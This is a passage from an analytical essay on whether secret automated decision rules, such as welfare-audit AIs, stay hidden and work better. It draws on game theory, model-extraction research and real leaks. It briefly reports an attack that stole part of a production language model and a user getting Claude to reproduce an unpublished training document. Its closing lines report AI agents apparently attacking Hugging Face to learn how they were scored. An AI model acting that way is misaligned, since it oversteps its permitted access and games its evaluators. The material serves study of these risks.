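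This is good evidence against the second premise, because it comes from people whose income was at stake over several years, whereas each challenge in Nairobi lasted a week. Rahman documents a harm that would not show up in a comparison of error rates, which is that some people avoid a rule when they cannot understand it. The evidence doesn't show that the hidden score judged freelancers less accurately than the open one. The hidden score may well have been an improvement, since the old ratings put almost everyone near the top.

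### Which rules secrecy helps

In the Nairobi experiment, disclosing a standard rule increased its error, while Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding a robust rule increased its error. The example of the lender with 1,000 applicants shows how both results can hold. The table gives the number of applicants the lender misjudges with a cutoff of 650, which would be right if nobody adapted, and with a cutoff of 700, which is right if everyone knows it and adapts.

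| What applicants do | Errors with a cutoff of 650 | Errors with a cutoff of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their score | 0 | 250 |
| Everyone knows the cutoff and responds | 250 | 0 |
| Everyone thinks it is 10 points lower than it is | 0 | 250 |
| Everyone thinks it is 10 points higher than it is | 200 | 50 |

Hiding the cutoff of 650 helps the lender whichever way applicants guess, because confusion stops some unqualified people from raising their scores enough to pass. The price of opacity is therefore negative, at −0.25 or −0.05 depending on the guess. The cutoff of 700 relies on qualified people knowing how far they have to raise their scores, so hiding it hurts the lender either way. In general, secrecy helps a rule designed for people who don't respond to it, but can harm one designed for people who do.

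Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, tested what happens when a rule designed to be public is kept partly secret. They used US census data to train a rule that predicts whether someone has a job, assuming that people would know the rule and respond to it. They then announced only a range for the weight it gave each fact about a person. As they widened the range, accuracy quickly fell to 50%, no better than guessing, since about half the people in the data had jobs. When they designed the rule and the ranges together, accuracy rose instead, so the damage came from adding secrecy to a rule designed for openness. The people in this experiment were simulated and extremely cautious, changing their details only if every rule in the announced range would then approve them. Real people would probably take more chances.

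In Nairobi, however, even the strategy-robust rule did slightly better when hidden. One likely reason is that the app's payments rose gradually with each change in behaviour, so someone who guessed the rule slightly wrong got a slightly wrong payment. A loan applicant who stops one point short of a cutoff, by contrast, gets no loan. Another likely reason is that the Nairobi rule was robust in a different way, which did not need honest participants to change anything. Secrecy is most likely to make a robust rule's decisions worse when the rule has a sharp cutoff and qualified people must make an effort to reach it.

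Ghalme and colleagues also simulated a population of two overlapping groups in which hiding the rule clearly reduced errors, however much people learned about it. So it isn't safe to assume that a robust rule should always be open. An operator has to check who would end up in the enlargement set and whether most of them are qualified.

The details of the rule matter in other kinds of system too. A European Union directive requires countries to make ride-hailing companies explain the main parameters of their automated decisions by December 2026. To see what might happen, Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated a day in Manhattan with 500 drivers, each an AI language model trying to maximise its own income. They compared two policies for paying idle drivers to move to busier areas. One reacts to passengers the platform has just lost, and the other forecasts demand.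 When all the drivers followed instructions, the two policies earned the platform almost the same profit.

Explaining the rules to self-interested drivers cut the platform's profit by 3.7% under the reactive policy and left it essentially unchanged under the forecasting policy. Drivers who didn't know the reactive rule turned down about 78% of the paid offers to relocate, but many then drove without pay to where the platform wanted them. Once they understood the rule, they accepted 75% of the offers, and the platform had to pay for moves it had been getting free. The forecasting policy made fewer and cheaper offers, so the platform had less profit to lose by explaining it. In this case, secrecy benefited the platform partly because it kept drivers from taking money they were offered.

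Most of the official systems described earlier seem more like the 650 cutoff than the 700 one. For example, nothing in the public record of the DWP's advances model suggests that the department designed it for claimants who know how it works. The research on robust rules therefore gives the department little reason to think its secrecy is causing errors, but it does suggest that secrecy helps partly because of how the department built the model.

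An operator could, in principle, design a secret rule around people's guesses about it. Ghalme and colleagues proved that a decision-maker who can predict those guesses can learn a rule that works well given those guesses. If the lender knew that applicants believed the cutoff was 690, it could set the real one at 690 and reduce its errors from 250 to 50, though the applicants would then be right. If it knew that they believed the cutoff was 710, it could set the real one at 650 and make no errors, but everyone who started between 660 and 709 would raise their score even though they already qualified. The lender would have to find out what applicants believed and keep checking, because every loan decision would give them new evidence about the rule.

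## What people can infer from an AI's actions

A single decision gives only weak evidence about the rule behind it, but the evidence accumulates over many decisions. Suppose nobody leaks the audit AI's policy or submits fake claims to test it, and people only notice who gets audited. The policy can then stay hidden for as long as the agency needs, as the third premise requires, only if people learn slowly enough from what they see.

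### Counting audits

Imagine a claimant who wonders whether the AI audits 20% of shift workers or only 5%, and who starts out thinking the two equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, each case she hears about multiplies the odds by how much likelier that case is at one rate than at the other. An audited shift worker multiplies the odds in favour of 20% by 0.20/0.05, or 4. A shift worker who escapes audit multiplies them by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If the true rate is 20%, the average evidence per case, in natural logarithms, is:

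0.2 × ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.95) ≈ 0.14

The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. To reach odds of 100 to 1, she needs ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, which takes about 33 cases on average. If the true rate is 5%, she needs about 49 cases to become equally sure of that. Telling apart rates that are close together takes many more cases, about 4,600 to tell 6% from 5%.

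A claimant who learned only from her own yearly claim would need 33 years to collect enough cases, but 33 shift workers who compare notes can do it in one year. If the agency handles three million claims a year, even a group that makes up one claimant in 10,000 files 300 claims, and its members need to share only about one in nine.

People also have to work out which facts to look at, but this takes relatively few extra cases. Suppose they start with a list of 1,000 facts that might attract audits and have no reason to suspect shift work more than the others. The odds against shift work are then about 1,000 to 1, and overcoming them takes another 6.9 nats of evidence, or 49 more cases.

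Learning the whole rule is far harder. If it combines 20 yes-or-no facts in an arbitrary way, there are more than a million kinds of claim, and three million claims provide an average of about three examples of each. People would find out that shift work makes an audit more likely long before they knew what happens to a shift worker who also rents, has two children and declared late. A rule in which facts matter only in combination could stay hidden for a long time.

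There is some evidence that news of audits spreads among taxpayers. Alm, Jackson and McKee, in *The Effects of Communication Among Taxpayers on Compliance*, cite studies in which changes in US audit rates seemed to affect taxpayers who were not audited. A laboratory study, *Getting the word out*, compared official announcements about audits with informal talk among taxpayers. It found that the effect of news about past audits depended on whether people already knew the audit rate when they filed. This research concerns a single number, the audit rate, whereas the freelancers in Rahman's study failed to work out a whole rule that kept changing.

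### Using a secret gives it away

An operator that knows people are watching could act on its private knowledge less often to avoid revealing it. In the 1960s, the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out when this is worthwhile, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) surveys the theory they founded.

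In their model, two players repeat a *zero-sum* game many times, so whatever one player gains the other loses. At the start, chance picks one of two possible states of the world, *a* or *b*, and only one player learns which. Both see every move, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs along the way. Each wants the best average result over the long run. The secret here is a fact, namely which state chance picked. A policy that uses this fact has to differ between the two states, so anyone who watches the decisions can learn something about the state.

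Renault illustrates the theory with three small payoff tables. Each fits a story about the audit AI and a group of cheats.

The agency can use either of two claim forms, and only the AI knows which one has a loophole. Each month the cheats prepare for one of the forms, and the agency loses 1 if it uses the faulty form and they have prepared for it. The AI should use the sound form every month. The cheats will learn which form is sound, but they can't exploit it, so the agency never loses anything. If the AI ignored what it knew and picked a form at random, the agency would lose 1/4 a month on average.

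Each month an agency checks either earnings or rent, and cheats lie about one or the other. The agency has good records for only one of the two, and only the AI has the information about which one. The agency gains 1 if it checks the item the cheats lied about and has good records for that item. If the AI always picks the item with good records, the agency gains 1/2 on average in the first month. That first check shows the cheats which item to avoid lying about, so the agency gains nothing after that. If the AI instead picks an item at random every month, the agency gains 1/4 a month on average indefinitely, which adds up to 3 over a year, compared with 1/2.

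The cheats can now also lie about both items, and the payoffs are different. If they tell one big lie, the agency gains 4 when it has good records for that item and nothing when it doesn't, whatever it checks. If they tell small lies about both items, the agency gains 2 by checking the item with good records and loses 2 by checking the other.

In this last game, fully using the information is worthless in the long run, because the cheats will tell a big lie about the item with bad records. Ignoring the information is also worthless, because the cheats will tell two small lies and the agency's gains and losses will cancel out.

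The AI does better by revealing part of what it knows. At the start, it picks one item to check every month, choosing the one with good records with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4. Cheats who see it checking earnings will conclude that the odds are 3 to 1 that the earnings records are good. If they then tell a big lie about rent, they lose 4 with probability 1/4, an average loss of 1. If they tell two small lies, they lose 2 with probability 3/4 and gain 2 with probability 1/4, which is also an average loss of 1. If they tell a big lie about earnings, they lose 3. The agency therefore gains at least 1 a month, because what the cheats learn makes two small lies a losing choice but doesn't let them tell a big lie safely.

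### How much the AI should reveal

Let *p* be the probability that the cheats give to the earnings records being the good ones. It starts at 1/2. When the AI picks its item in the last game, *p* moves to 3/4 or to 1/4, each with probability 1/2. The average of the two is still 1/2, and this holds in general. If the cheats know the AI's strategy and reason correctly, the beliefs they might end up with must average out to the belief they started with:

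p = Σ λₛpₛ

Here λₛ is the probability that the AI makes move *s*, and pₛ is what the cheats believe after seeing it. The AI can't mislead such people on average, but it can split their belief into any set of beliefs that averages to *p*. It does this by making move *s* in state *k* with probability λₛpₛᵏ/pᵏ, where the superscript marks the probability of state *k*. In the example, that probability is (1/2 × 3/4)/(1/2), or 3/4.

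Aumann and Maschler used this idea to find the most the AI can secure. Let u(p) be the AI's average gain if it ignores its information and the cheats hold belief *p*. A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph of u traces cav u, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. They proved that the long-run value of the game is cav u(p). Wherever the string lies above the graph, the AI gains by splitting the cheats' beliefs between the two points on either side where the string touches the graph.

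With two forms, u(p) = −p(1−p), which is zero at both ends and dips between them. The string runs straight across at zero, so the AI should reveal everything. With earnings or rent, u(p) = p(1−p), which is an arch. The string lies on the graph, so the AI should reveal nothing. With a lie about both, the graph has peaks of height 1 at 1/4 and 3/4 and dips to 0 between them, so the AI should split beliefs between the peaks.

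The AI can do better than cav u for a while, but only by a shrinking amount. If *M* is the largest payoff in the game, ignoring its sign, the average gain over *T* rounds is at most:

cav u(p) + M × Σₖ √(pᵏ(1−pᵏ)) / √T

For earnings or rent, this limit is 1/4 + 1/√T, so the AI could average at most 0.35 over 100 months and 0.26 over 10,000. In any one round, the extra gain from using the secret is at most *M* times the change in belief it causes. The expected squares of all the changes in the probability of a state add up to no more than p(1−p), however long the game lasts. The average change per round therefore shrinks as 1/√T, and so does the limit on the average extra gain.

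All of this assumes that the cheats can work out what each move implies, which requires knowing the AI's strategy. A secretive operator hides that strategy, but in the Aumann–Maschler game, hiding it doesn't help in the long run. Renault describes a way for the uninformed player to respond without knowing the other player's strategy. The cheats track how much the agency would have gained so far in each possible state, and choose their lies to keep all of these totals down. This holds the agency to cav u(p) plus a term that again shrinks as 1/√T. The cheats do need to know the possible states and the payoffs in each, and to see every move.

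The result depends on the agency caring about its average gain. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) studies other long-run goals, such as keeping the frequency of successes above some threshold. The informed player can still secure cav u, and needs to reveal information only once, at the start. But the opponent now needs to know the informed player's strategy to respond best, and may have no single response that works against all strategies. An agency with a goal like this might gain something by hiding its strategy as well as its information.

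### How people play these games

Jacquemet and Koessler tested the theory on about 160 people in a laboratory in Strasbourg (*Using or Hiding Private Information?*, 2011). They used three games, with somewhat different payoffs from Renault's. The informed player should reveal everything in one game, almost nothing in another, and part of the information in the third. Each pair of players kept the same roles and played one of these games 20 times, for between one and five rounds each time. Both players saw all the moves, but the uninformed player learned the state and the payoffs only when a game ended. The researchers paid one euro per point, averaged over three randomly chosen games.

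Their game of concealment is the earnings-or-rent game with a prize of 10 points instead of 1. The table gives the informed player's average points per round. In a control group, neither player knew the state.

| Rounds in the game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players play perfectly | 5.00 | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.07 |
| Informed players in the experiment | 4.62 | 3.14 | 3.53 | 3.09 | 2.65 |
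| Same role in the control group | 2.19 | 2.50 | 2.85 | 2.47 | 2.10 |
| Always using the information against a perfect opponent | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Perfect play earns more than the 2.5 points a player gets by ignoring the information, because the player can safely use it in the last round, when the opponent can no longer respond.

Informed players used their information well when using it helped them. In the game where they should reveal everything, they made the move their information favoured 94% to 100% of the time. In the game where they should reveal only part of their information, in theory they should make that move about 75% of the time before the last round. They did so about 66% to 89% of the time in games of three to five rounds.

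The informed players had more trouble hiding what they knew. In five-round games of concealment, they should have made the move favoured by the true state about half the time until the last round. Instead, they made it 58% of the time in the first round, 71% in the second, 74% in the third and 85% in the fourth. They held back more when more rounds remained, which is when revealing the secret would hurt them most. Their opponents paid attention to these moves, and scored 4.0 points a round after a run that mostly pointed to the wrong state, compared with 7.8 after one that mostly pointed to the right state.

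Even so, the informed players did better than the control group at every game length, partly because their opponents didn't take full advantage of what they saw. A secret can therefore still be useful when its holder's actions partly reveal it, at least over five rounds.

An AI might hide its information better than these players did, since a computer can easily ignore information and choose at random. But the operator has to design it to do that. An AI trained only to make each audit as productive as possible will check the item with good records every time, like a player who always uses the information. Its training doesn't account for what cheats can learn from earlier audits.

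### Reputations that wear out

An operator may also want to hide how strict it is. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a long-lived player who faces a series of newcomers, each of whom plays once and knows what happened before. One of their examples can describe an agency and its claimants. These are the agency's payoffs:

| | Claimant is honest | Claimant cheats |
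|---|---|---|
| Agency audits thoroughly | 2 | 0 |
| Agency audits lightly | 3 | 1 |

Thorough audits are expensive, so the agency prefers light ones whatever the claimant does. The claimant prefers to be honest if audits are thorough and to cheat if they are light. If everyone knows the agency's preferences and the two meet only once, the agency audits lightly, the claimant cheats, and the agency gets a payoff of 1. It would get 2 if it could commit to thorough audits.

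Now suppose claimants think there is some chance that the agency really is bound to audit thoroughly. An ordinary agency can take advantage of this by auditing thoroughly enough to keep them guessing. Earlier work by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed that a sufficiently patient agency can earn an average of almost 2 or more in this way, with later payoffs counting for slightly less than earlier ones. Cripps and colleagues proved that the uncertainty cannot last. In any Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone, claimants eventually become certain that an ordinary agency is ordinary. Their theorem has three conditions:

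- Claimants see only a noisy signal of how the agency audits, and every signal is possible whatever it does.
- With enough signals, claimants could tell the agency's possible actions apart by how often each signal appears.
- Claimants have a single best response to the bound agency's behaviour, and an ordinary agency would not choose to behave that way in the face of that response.

The proof works by contradiction. If claimants stayed unsure forever whether the agency was bound, an ordinary agency's signals would have to look like a bound one's, so claimants would expect thorough audits and be honest. But their beliefs would have settled by then, and one more month of signals would hardly change them. An ordinary agency could save money by auditing lightly that month, with almost no harm to its reputation. It would have the same reason to do so the next month, and the many lapses would together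 reveal that it was not bound.

The agency's reputation can last longer when claimants see its actions more clearly. If they could see exactly how it audits, a single lapse would expose it, and fear of exposure could keep it thorough forever. Visibility doesn't help much when an AI chooses audits partly by chance, because a claimant who sees every audit still can't tell a change in the odds from luck. Cripps and colleagues note that their theorem also covers perfectly visible actions if the bound player chooses among all its actions at random.

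The claimants in this model share one public record, so the agency always knows what they believe. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extends the result to a long-lived observer whose beliefs the other player cannot see. It also shows that a single limit on how long reputations last holds across all equilibria, so an agency can't prolong its reputation indefinitely by moving to a different equilibrium. *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (Gossner, 2011) bounds the value of a reputation while it lasts, using relative entropy, the same measure that gives an average of 0.14 nats for each case a claimant hears about.

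The theorem implies that if a secret policy deters people because they think it is stricter than it is, the deterrent will fade as they observe the AI's actions. It does not imply this when the policy really is as strict as people fear. It also applies only to the long run, so an agency that needs its secret for only two years may keep the deterrent for that long.

### Changing the policy to stay hidden

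Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing people's uncertainty. An operator could try to renew it by changing the AI's policy before people work it out.

The theory gives this idea some support. In one version of earnings or rent, the agency's good records switch between earnings and rent. Each month they stay the same with probability ρ. Everyone knows ρ, but only the AI knows which records are currently good. If ρ is 1/2, last month's audits don't help predict this month's, so the AI can use its information freely and gain 1/2 a month forever. If ρ is between 1/2 and 2/3, its best average gain is ρ/(4ρ−1), which falls to 0.40 at 2/3. Bressaud and Quas (2014) proved in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information* that the strategy that earns this remains the best for ρ up to about 0.719, but not at about 0.733. If the records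 never switch, the AI's best average gain is 0.25.

*Value of Persistent Information* (Peski and Toikka, 2017) shows that the pattern is fairly general. In any zero-sum game with two states that are equally likely to switch, the informed player does no better, and often worse, as ρ, the probability that the state stays the same, rises from 1/2 towards 1. In some games, though, the informed player would prefer a state that never changes to one that changes slowly.

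Occasionally replacing a player can also protect its reputation. *Impermanent types and permanent reputations* examines a long-lived player that is sometimes replaced at random by another, without anyone else noticing. If replacements are rare and the player is patient enough, it can earn almost as much as if it could commit to a policy, no matter how long the game has already lasted. An agency that sometimes replaced its audit AI without announcing it might get a similar benefit.

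In the game with changing records, the AI always checks the item that is worth checking. Because that item changes, the AI's reasons stay hidden without reducing its gain. An operator whose circumstances stay the same has to depart from its best policy to hide its reasons. If the agency's good records are always for earnings, and it switches between earnings and rent so that cheats can't predict its checks, it is again ignoring its information and gains 1/4.

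The policy would also have to change quickly. Suppose 300,000 of the agency's three million yearly claims come from shift workers, and one in a hundred of them posts the result online. With 250 posts a month, people could tell a 20% audit rate from a 5% one in about four days. To keep them from working out the current rate, the agency would have to change how it treats shift workers roughly twice a week. If an audit takes a month to finish, the agency would have changed the rule several times before it knew whether the first version had found any errors. It would also have to recheck any promise about how few honest claimants the AI audits each time the rule changed. And people who remembered the old versions would keep responding to them, as in Shao and colleagues' model.

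Changing the policy slowly is more practical, but only for facts that people can't learn quickly, such as those that affect few claims or only slightly change the odds of an audit.

### How real claimants differ from the players

Most of this theory comes from zero-sum games, which are a good model of an agency facing determined fraudsters, but most claimants are not fraudsters. An honest claimant and the agency both want the AI to recognise that her claim is correct, and she can use what she learns about the rule to make her claim clearer.

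Renault's survey also covers games in which the players' interests partly agree, so the informed player may reveal information on purpose. In a *joint plan*, the informed player sends a message through its opening moves, and both players then follow an agreed pattern, with a penalty for the uninformed player if it departs. The uninformed player can trust the message only if the informed player would gain nothing by sending a different one. For example, if an agency had no reason to mislead claimants about what good evidence of earnings looks like, it could use its early decisions to show them.

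Real claimants also see very few of an agency's moves, unlike the players in these games, who see every move. Even the people SyRI flagged might not have known they were flagged. An agency cannot hide an audit from the person it audits, but she may not know which of her details led to it. If most shift workers also declare late, people can't tell from a forum full of their stories whether shift work or late declaration led to the audits.

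The cases people hear about are also a biased sample. Suppose claimants who face an audit are four times as likely to post about it as those who don't. If the true audit rate is 5%, audits will make up about 17% of the posts. A reader who treats the posts as a random sample will need about 46 of them to become 100 to 1 sure that the rate is 20% rather than 5%, and reading more will make her more confident in the wrong rate.

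A claimant reading a forum can still learn which groups the AI audits most, even if people who were audited are more likely to post. If the AI audits 20% of shift workers and 5% of office workers, and audited people in both groups are four times as likely to post as the rest, audits will make up 50% of the shift workers' posts and 17% of the office workers'. Both figures are far too high, but they correctly show which group is audited more, and that is mainly what a claimant needs to know to avoid an audit. Organised fraudsters have better data than any forum, because they know exactly what they wrote on each claim and what happened to it. They can learn even more by deliberately varying their claims to test the rule.

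## Leaks and reverse engineering

A fraudster who files claims to test how they are decided learns much faster than a claimant who waits to hear about other people's results. In a passage from their 2016 work on strategic classification, which Ghalme and colleagues quote, Hardt and colleagues called secrecy "not a robust solution" because information about a rule may leak and outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions. Experience since then has been more mixed, with some rules becoming almost completely known and others staying secret despite years of effort by people with good reasons to want them.

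### Probing with test cases

Suppose a lender approves everyone whose score reaches a secret cutoff on a scale of 1 to 1,000, and a fraudster can submit applications with any score. He first submits one with a score of 500. From the lender's decision he learns whether the cutoff is above 500, which rules out half the possibilities. He then tests the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ten tests are enough to find the cutoff, because ten halvings can separate 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, and 20 tests would be enough for a scale of a million points.

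Most rules use more than one fact. If each of 20 facts simply adds points to a score, the fraudster can repeat the search on one fact at a time while keeping the other 19 fixed, which takes roughly 200 tests in all. If the facts matter only in combination, this method fails, and he may have to test a large share of the roughly one million possible kinds of claim.

Random audits also make a secret rule harder to discover by probing. Suppose the benefits agency audits 20% of claims that score above a secret threshold and 5% of those below it. It takes about 40 claims to tell those rates apart, so a ten-step search for the threshold would take about 400 claims and trigger dozens of audits. A gang would have to file all of those claims under different names.

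Someone probing a commercial AI model over the internet faces fewer obstacles, because each test costs a fraction of a cent and nobody checks who is asking. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, and estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. That layer is a small part of a model. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder after learning of it. An operator who notices probing can often make it harder too, for example by limiting how many tests one person can run.

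### What explanations give away

A single decision that comes with a reason can reveal as much as many tests. If the lender tells an applicant who scored 640 that she needed 700, she learns from one refusal what the fraudster learned from ten applications. Researchers call such a reason a *counterfactual explanation* because it describes the nearest case in which the decision would have been different.

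A *gradient explanation* describes how much the output would change if each fact changed slightly. When a score is a weighted sum, those amounts are the weights. An applicant who learns that each house move lowers her score by 12 points and each late payment by 30 also knows how much they lower everyone else's.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) measured how much explanations help someone copy a model that recognises images. A copy of a small neural network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient explanations. Without explanations, it took 1,000 of the network's answers. On a harder set of photographs, the figures were 100 explanations and 10,000 answers.

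More recent work extends this to other models and explanations. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, includes one that uses counterfactual explanations to reconstruct decision trees exactly, often with far fewer queries than an older method. Explanations help attackers less against larger networks. For two of the bigger image models in the review, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold, and the copies were held to a lower standard of accuracy. The studies also made different assumptions about the attacker, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

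In all of this research, the attacker chooses the cases. A claimant gets an explanation of only her own case, more likely a sentence about irregular income than a list of weights. But claimants can pool their explanations, and an agency can't easily write one that helps an honest claimant correct a mistake without also helping a dishonest one. The third premise, that the policy can stay hidden, is therefore less likely to hold if the affected people have a right to useful explanations.

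### Reconstruction by outsiders

Outsiders who can't test a system freely have to work from other material. Campaigners in Germany tried to collect decisions by SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau, which holds data on about 68 million people. Companies consult it before they open a bank account or sell a mobile phone contract. When the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch launched their OpenSCHUFA project in early 2018, nobody outside the bureau, "not even the German government", knew how it calculated its scores, according to AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA*.

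The project asked people to request their own credit reports and donate them. It led to more than 30,000 requests to SCHUFA, but only about 3,000 people donated their reports, the Open Knowledge Foundation reported that November. Journalists at Spiegel Online and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed roughly 2,000 of them and found that some people had poor scores even though SCHUFA had nothing negative on file about them. SCHUFA also used several versions of its scores at once, and in one case two versions differed by up to 10%, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*.

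The formula stayed hidden. Age, sex and frequent moves seemed to affect the score, but the data couldn't show by how much, or whether SCHUFA counted them separately or in combination. The donors were also not a representative sample. The organisers had planned to correct for that by appealing to particular groups, but in May 2018 the EU's new data protection law took effect and SCHUFA started giving people much less data, which made later donations useless to the project.

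Four years later, SCHUFA put a score simulator online but still kept the formula secret, as Basic Thinking's *Score Simulator so will die Schufa ihr Image aufpolieren* (2022) pointed out. The scores then in use dated from 2016, so the formula stayed secret for at least six years, despite a national campaign to expose it. The company eventually chose to be open. According to SCHUFA, it has since introduced a new score that adds up points for twelve criteria, which people can check for themselves.

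Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, use a mass surveillance system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to pick out people for investigation. Officials have sent some of them, mainly Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, to "political education" camps. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use to send information to the system and receive orders from it, and a Berlin security company reverse engineered the app.

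Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes a police app that was part of a mass surveillance system in Xinjiang. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention and 51 internet tools it treated as suspicious, including WhatsApp. The system also flagged people who used someone else's phone or more electricity than normal. Much of it seemed to consist of simple conditional rules, such as one to investigate if a car's driver was not its registered owner.

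Because the investigators had no password and did not connect to the system's servers, they could see what officers were told to look for, but not how the central system chose its targets or whether it used any sophisticated analysis. A leak later filled part of the gap. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analysed a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees, with a short reason for each detention. One woman was detained because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. Other reasons included repeatedly switching off a phone and being born after the 1980s. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) pieces together the workings of IJOP and five other surveillance and policing systems from public sources, but still warns of "inherent information gaps".

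These discoveries came too late for the people on the list, whose detentions began between mid-2016 and late 2018. A former resident told Human Rights Watch that people were frightened because they didn't know which apps or websites the police had banned. Many others said they had stopped saying anything of substance. People who didn't know the rule gave up a wide range of things in case it covered them, so secrecy changed their behaviour, contrary to the second premise.

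Journalists obtained a whole model from Rotterdam, mostly by requesting it. From 2017 to 2021, the city used machine learning to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those ranked highest. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, sent freedom of information requests to governments across Europe. Rotterdam's first reply included the code that built the model and a list of its variables, and the city handed over the model itself after a year of negotiation. It refused to release the training data, to protect people's privacy, but it sent charts of the data in a web file whose code turned out to contain the data.

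Because the reporters had the model, they could run as many tests as they liked. For example, they made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and compared the scores. Being female, young or a parent raised a person's score, and so did speaking poor Dutch. The model used 315 variables and combined 500 decision trees, so nobody could have worked out these effects from a few dozen letters.

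The reporters couldn't find out whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often, because the city withheld its investigation results for each group. They also couldn't determine how the model scored the city's welfare recipients as a whole, because they could run it only on its training data, which was not representative. They did learn that the secrecy had protected little of value, since by the city's own evaluation the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random.

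Rotterdam's model also provides some support for the third premise. Feathers (2023) points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public got a full picture of the model six years after its introduction, when the city had not used it for almost two years. The secrecy had therefore lasted as long as the city needed it. No other agency disclosed as much to Lighthouse as Rotterdam did.

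Feathers describes a secret in Michigan that lasted even longer. In 2013 the state introduced MiDAS, a system to detect unemployment benefit fraud. It had a 93% error rate and wrongly denied benefits to tens of thousands of people. Ten years later, the lawyers who represented them still didn't fully understand how it worked, and most of what they knew had come from lawsuits. One wasn't sure he had seen the actual algorithm. When campaigners asked other American agencies for test results on a commercial fraud detector, the agencies resisted or called the results confidential.

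An old secret can still do harm when it comes out, because old rules often stay in use. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* covers a Dutch fraud scorecard that became available nationally more than two decades ago. The Netherlands phased it out in 2020, but the reporters obtained documents showing that several municipalities were still using the same scoring algorithm in a different program.

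### Leaked documents and recovered text

Operators also reveal their rules by mistake. On 27 March 2024, more than 2,500 pages of Google's internal documentation for its search engine appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and stayed there until 7 May. Erfan Azimi, a search consultant, showed them to Rand Fishkin, who published the story in SparkToro's *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* (2024).

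The leaked pages list 14,014 attributes, which are pieces of information that Google's systems can store about websites, searches and clicks. They don't give the weight of any attribute or prove which ones affect the rankings. Utsav Gandhi compares them to ingredients without the recipe in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. Google confirmed to MediaPost that the documents were real but warned against drawing conclusions from "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information" (*Google Says Leaked Search Docs Are Real, But Cautions Industry On Context*).

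Website owners have strong reasons to want to know how Google ranks pages. Gandhi values the industry that helps them rise in search results at $74 billion. That industry has been able to study Google's rankings since 1998, with unlimited free searches, yet its experts still learned new things from the leak. This is the best evidence that a complicated rule can stay secret despite constant probing, especially when the operator keeps changing it.

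The leak did more damage to Google's credibility. The company had repeatedly denied that clicks on search results influence rankings, but the documents describe systems that record clicks in detail. It had also denied that new websites have to wait before they can rank well, but the documents list an attribute called "hostAge". Google may not use these attributes the way critics suspect. But an operator that makes false or misleading statements to protect a secret risks losing people's trust as well as the secret.

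A language model can also reveal documents it was trained on. In November 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long, unpublished document about the character and values the company wanted it to have. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed within days that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. She said the recovered versions were not always completely accurate, but most were close to the original. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026.

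Anthropic's model had memorised much of the document in training, so everyone with access to the model had some access to the text, without having to break into the company's computers or persuade an employee to talk. Rotterdam's decision trees couldn't have leaked this way because they only produce a score. If the benefits agency instead trained a language model on its written audit policy and let claimants talk to it, the agency would have to assume that some of them would extract the policy. Those claimants still wouldn't know how closely the AI followed it, because the rule a model learns can differ from the written description of how it should behave.

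### Cheaper discovery with AI

AI makes some of this work cheaper. Human Rights Watch needed a specialist company to take apart one phone app, and an AI agent can now do much of that kind of analysis. But the main obstacle in these projects was usually getting the information to analyse. OpenSCHUFA ran short of usable reports, Lighthouse spent nearly two years on requests and negotiations, and Human Rights Watch could not see inside the servers. Better analysis also can't remove the limits of probing, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, whoever chooses the questions.

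The bigger change may come from AI systems that act for many people at once. Suppose 1% of the agency's three million claims a year go through the same AI assistant. The company that runs it would see the results of 30,000 claims. If a tenth of those came from shift workers, it would have 3,000 cases, more than twice what it needs to tell a 7% audit rate from a 5% one. Unlike the readers of a claimants' forum, it would know exactly what each claim contained and see every claim that escaped audit. The assistant could then use this data to advise later claimants, even those who don't know there is a secret rule.

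AI agents may also try to discover such rules for their own purposes. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face mainly to learn how they were being scored.

### How long each layer stays hidden

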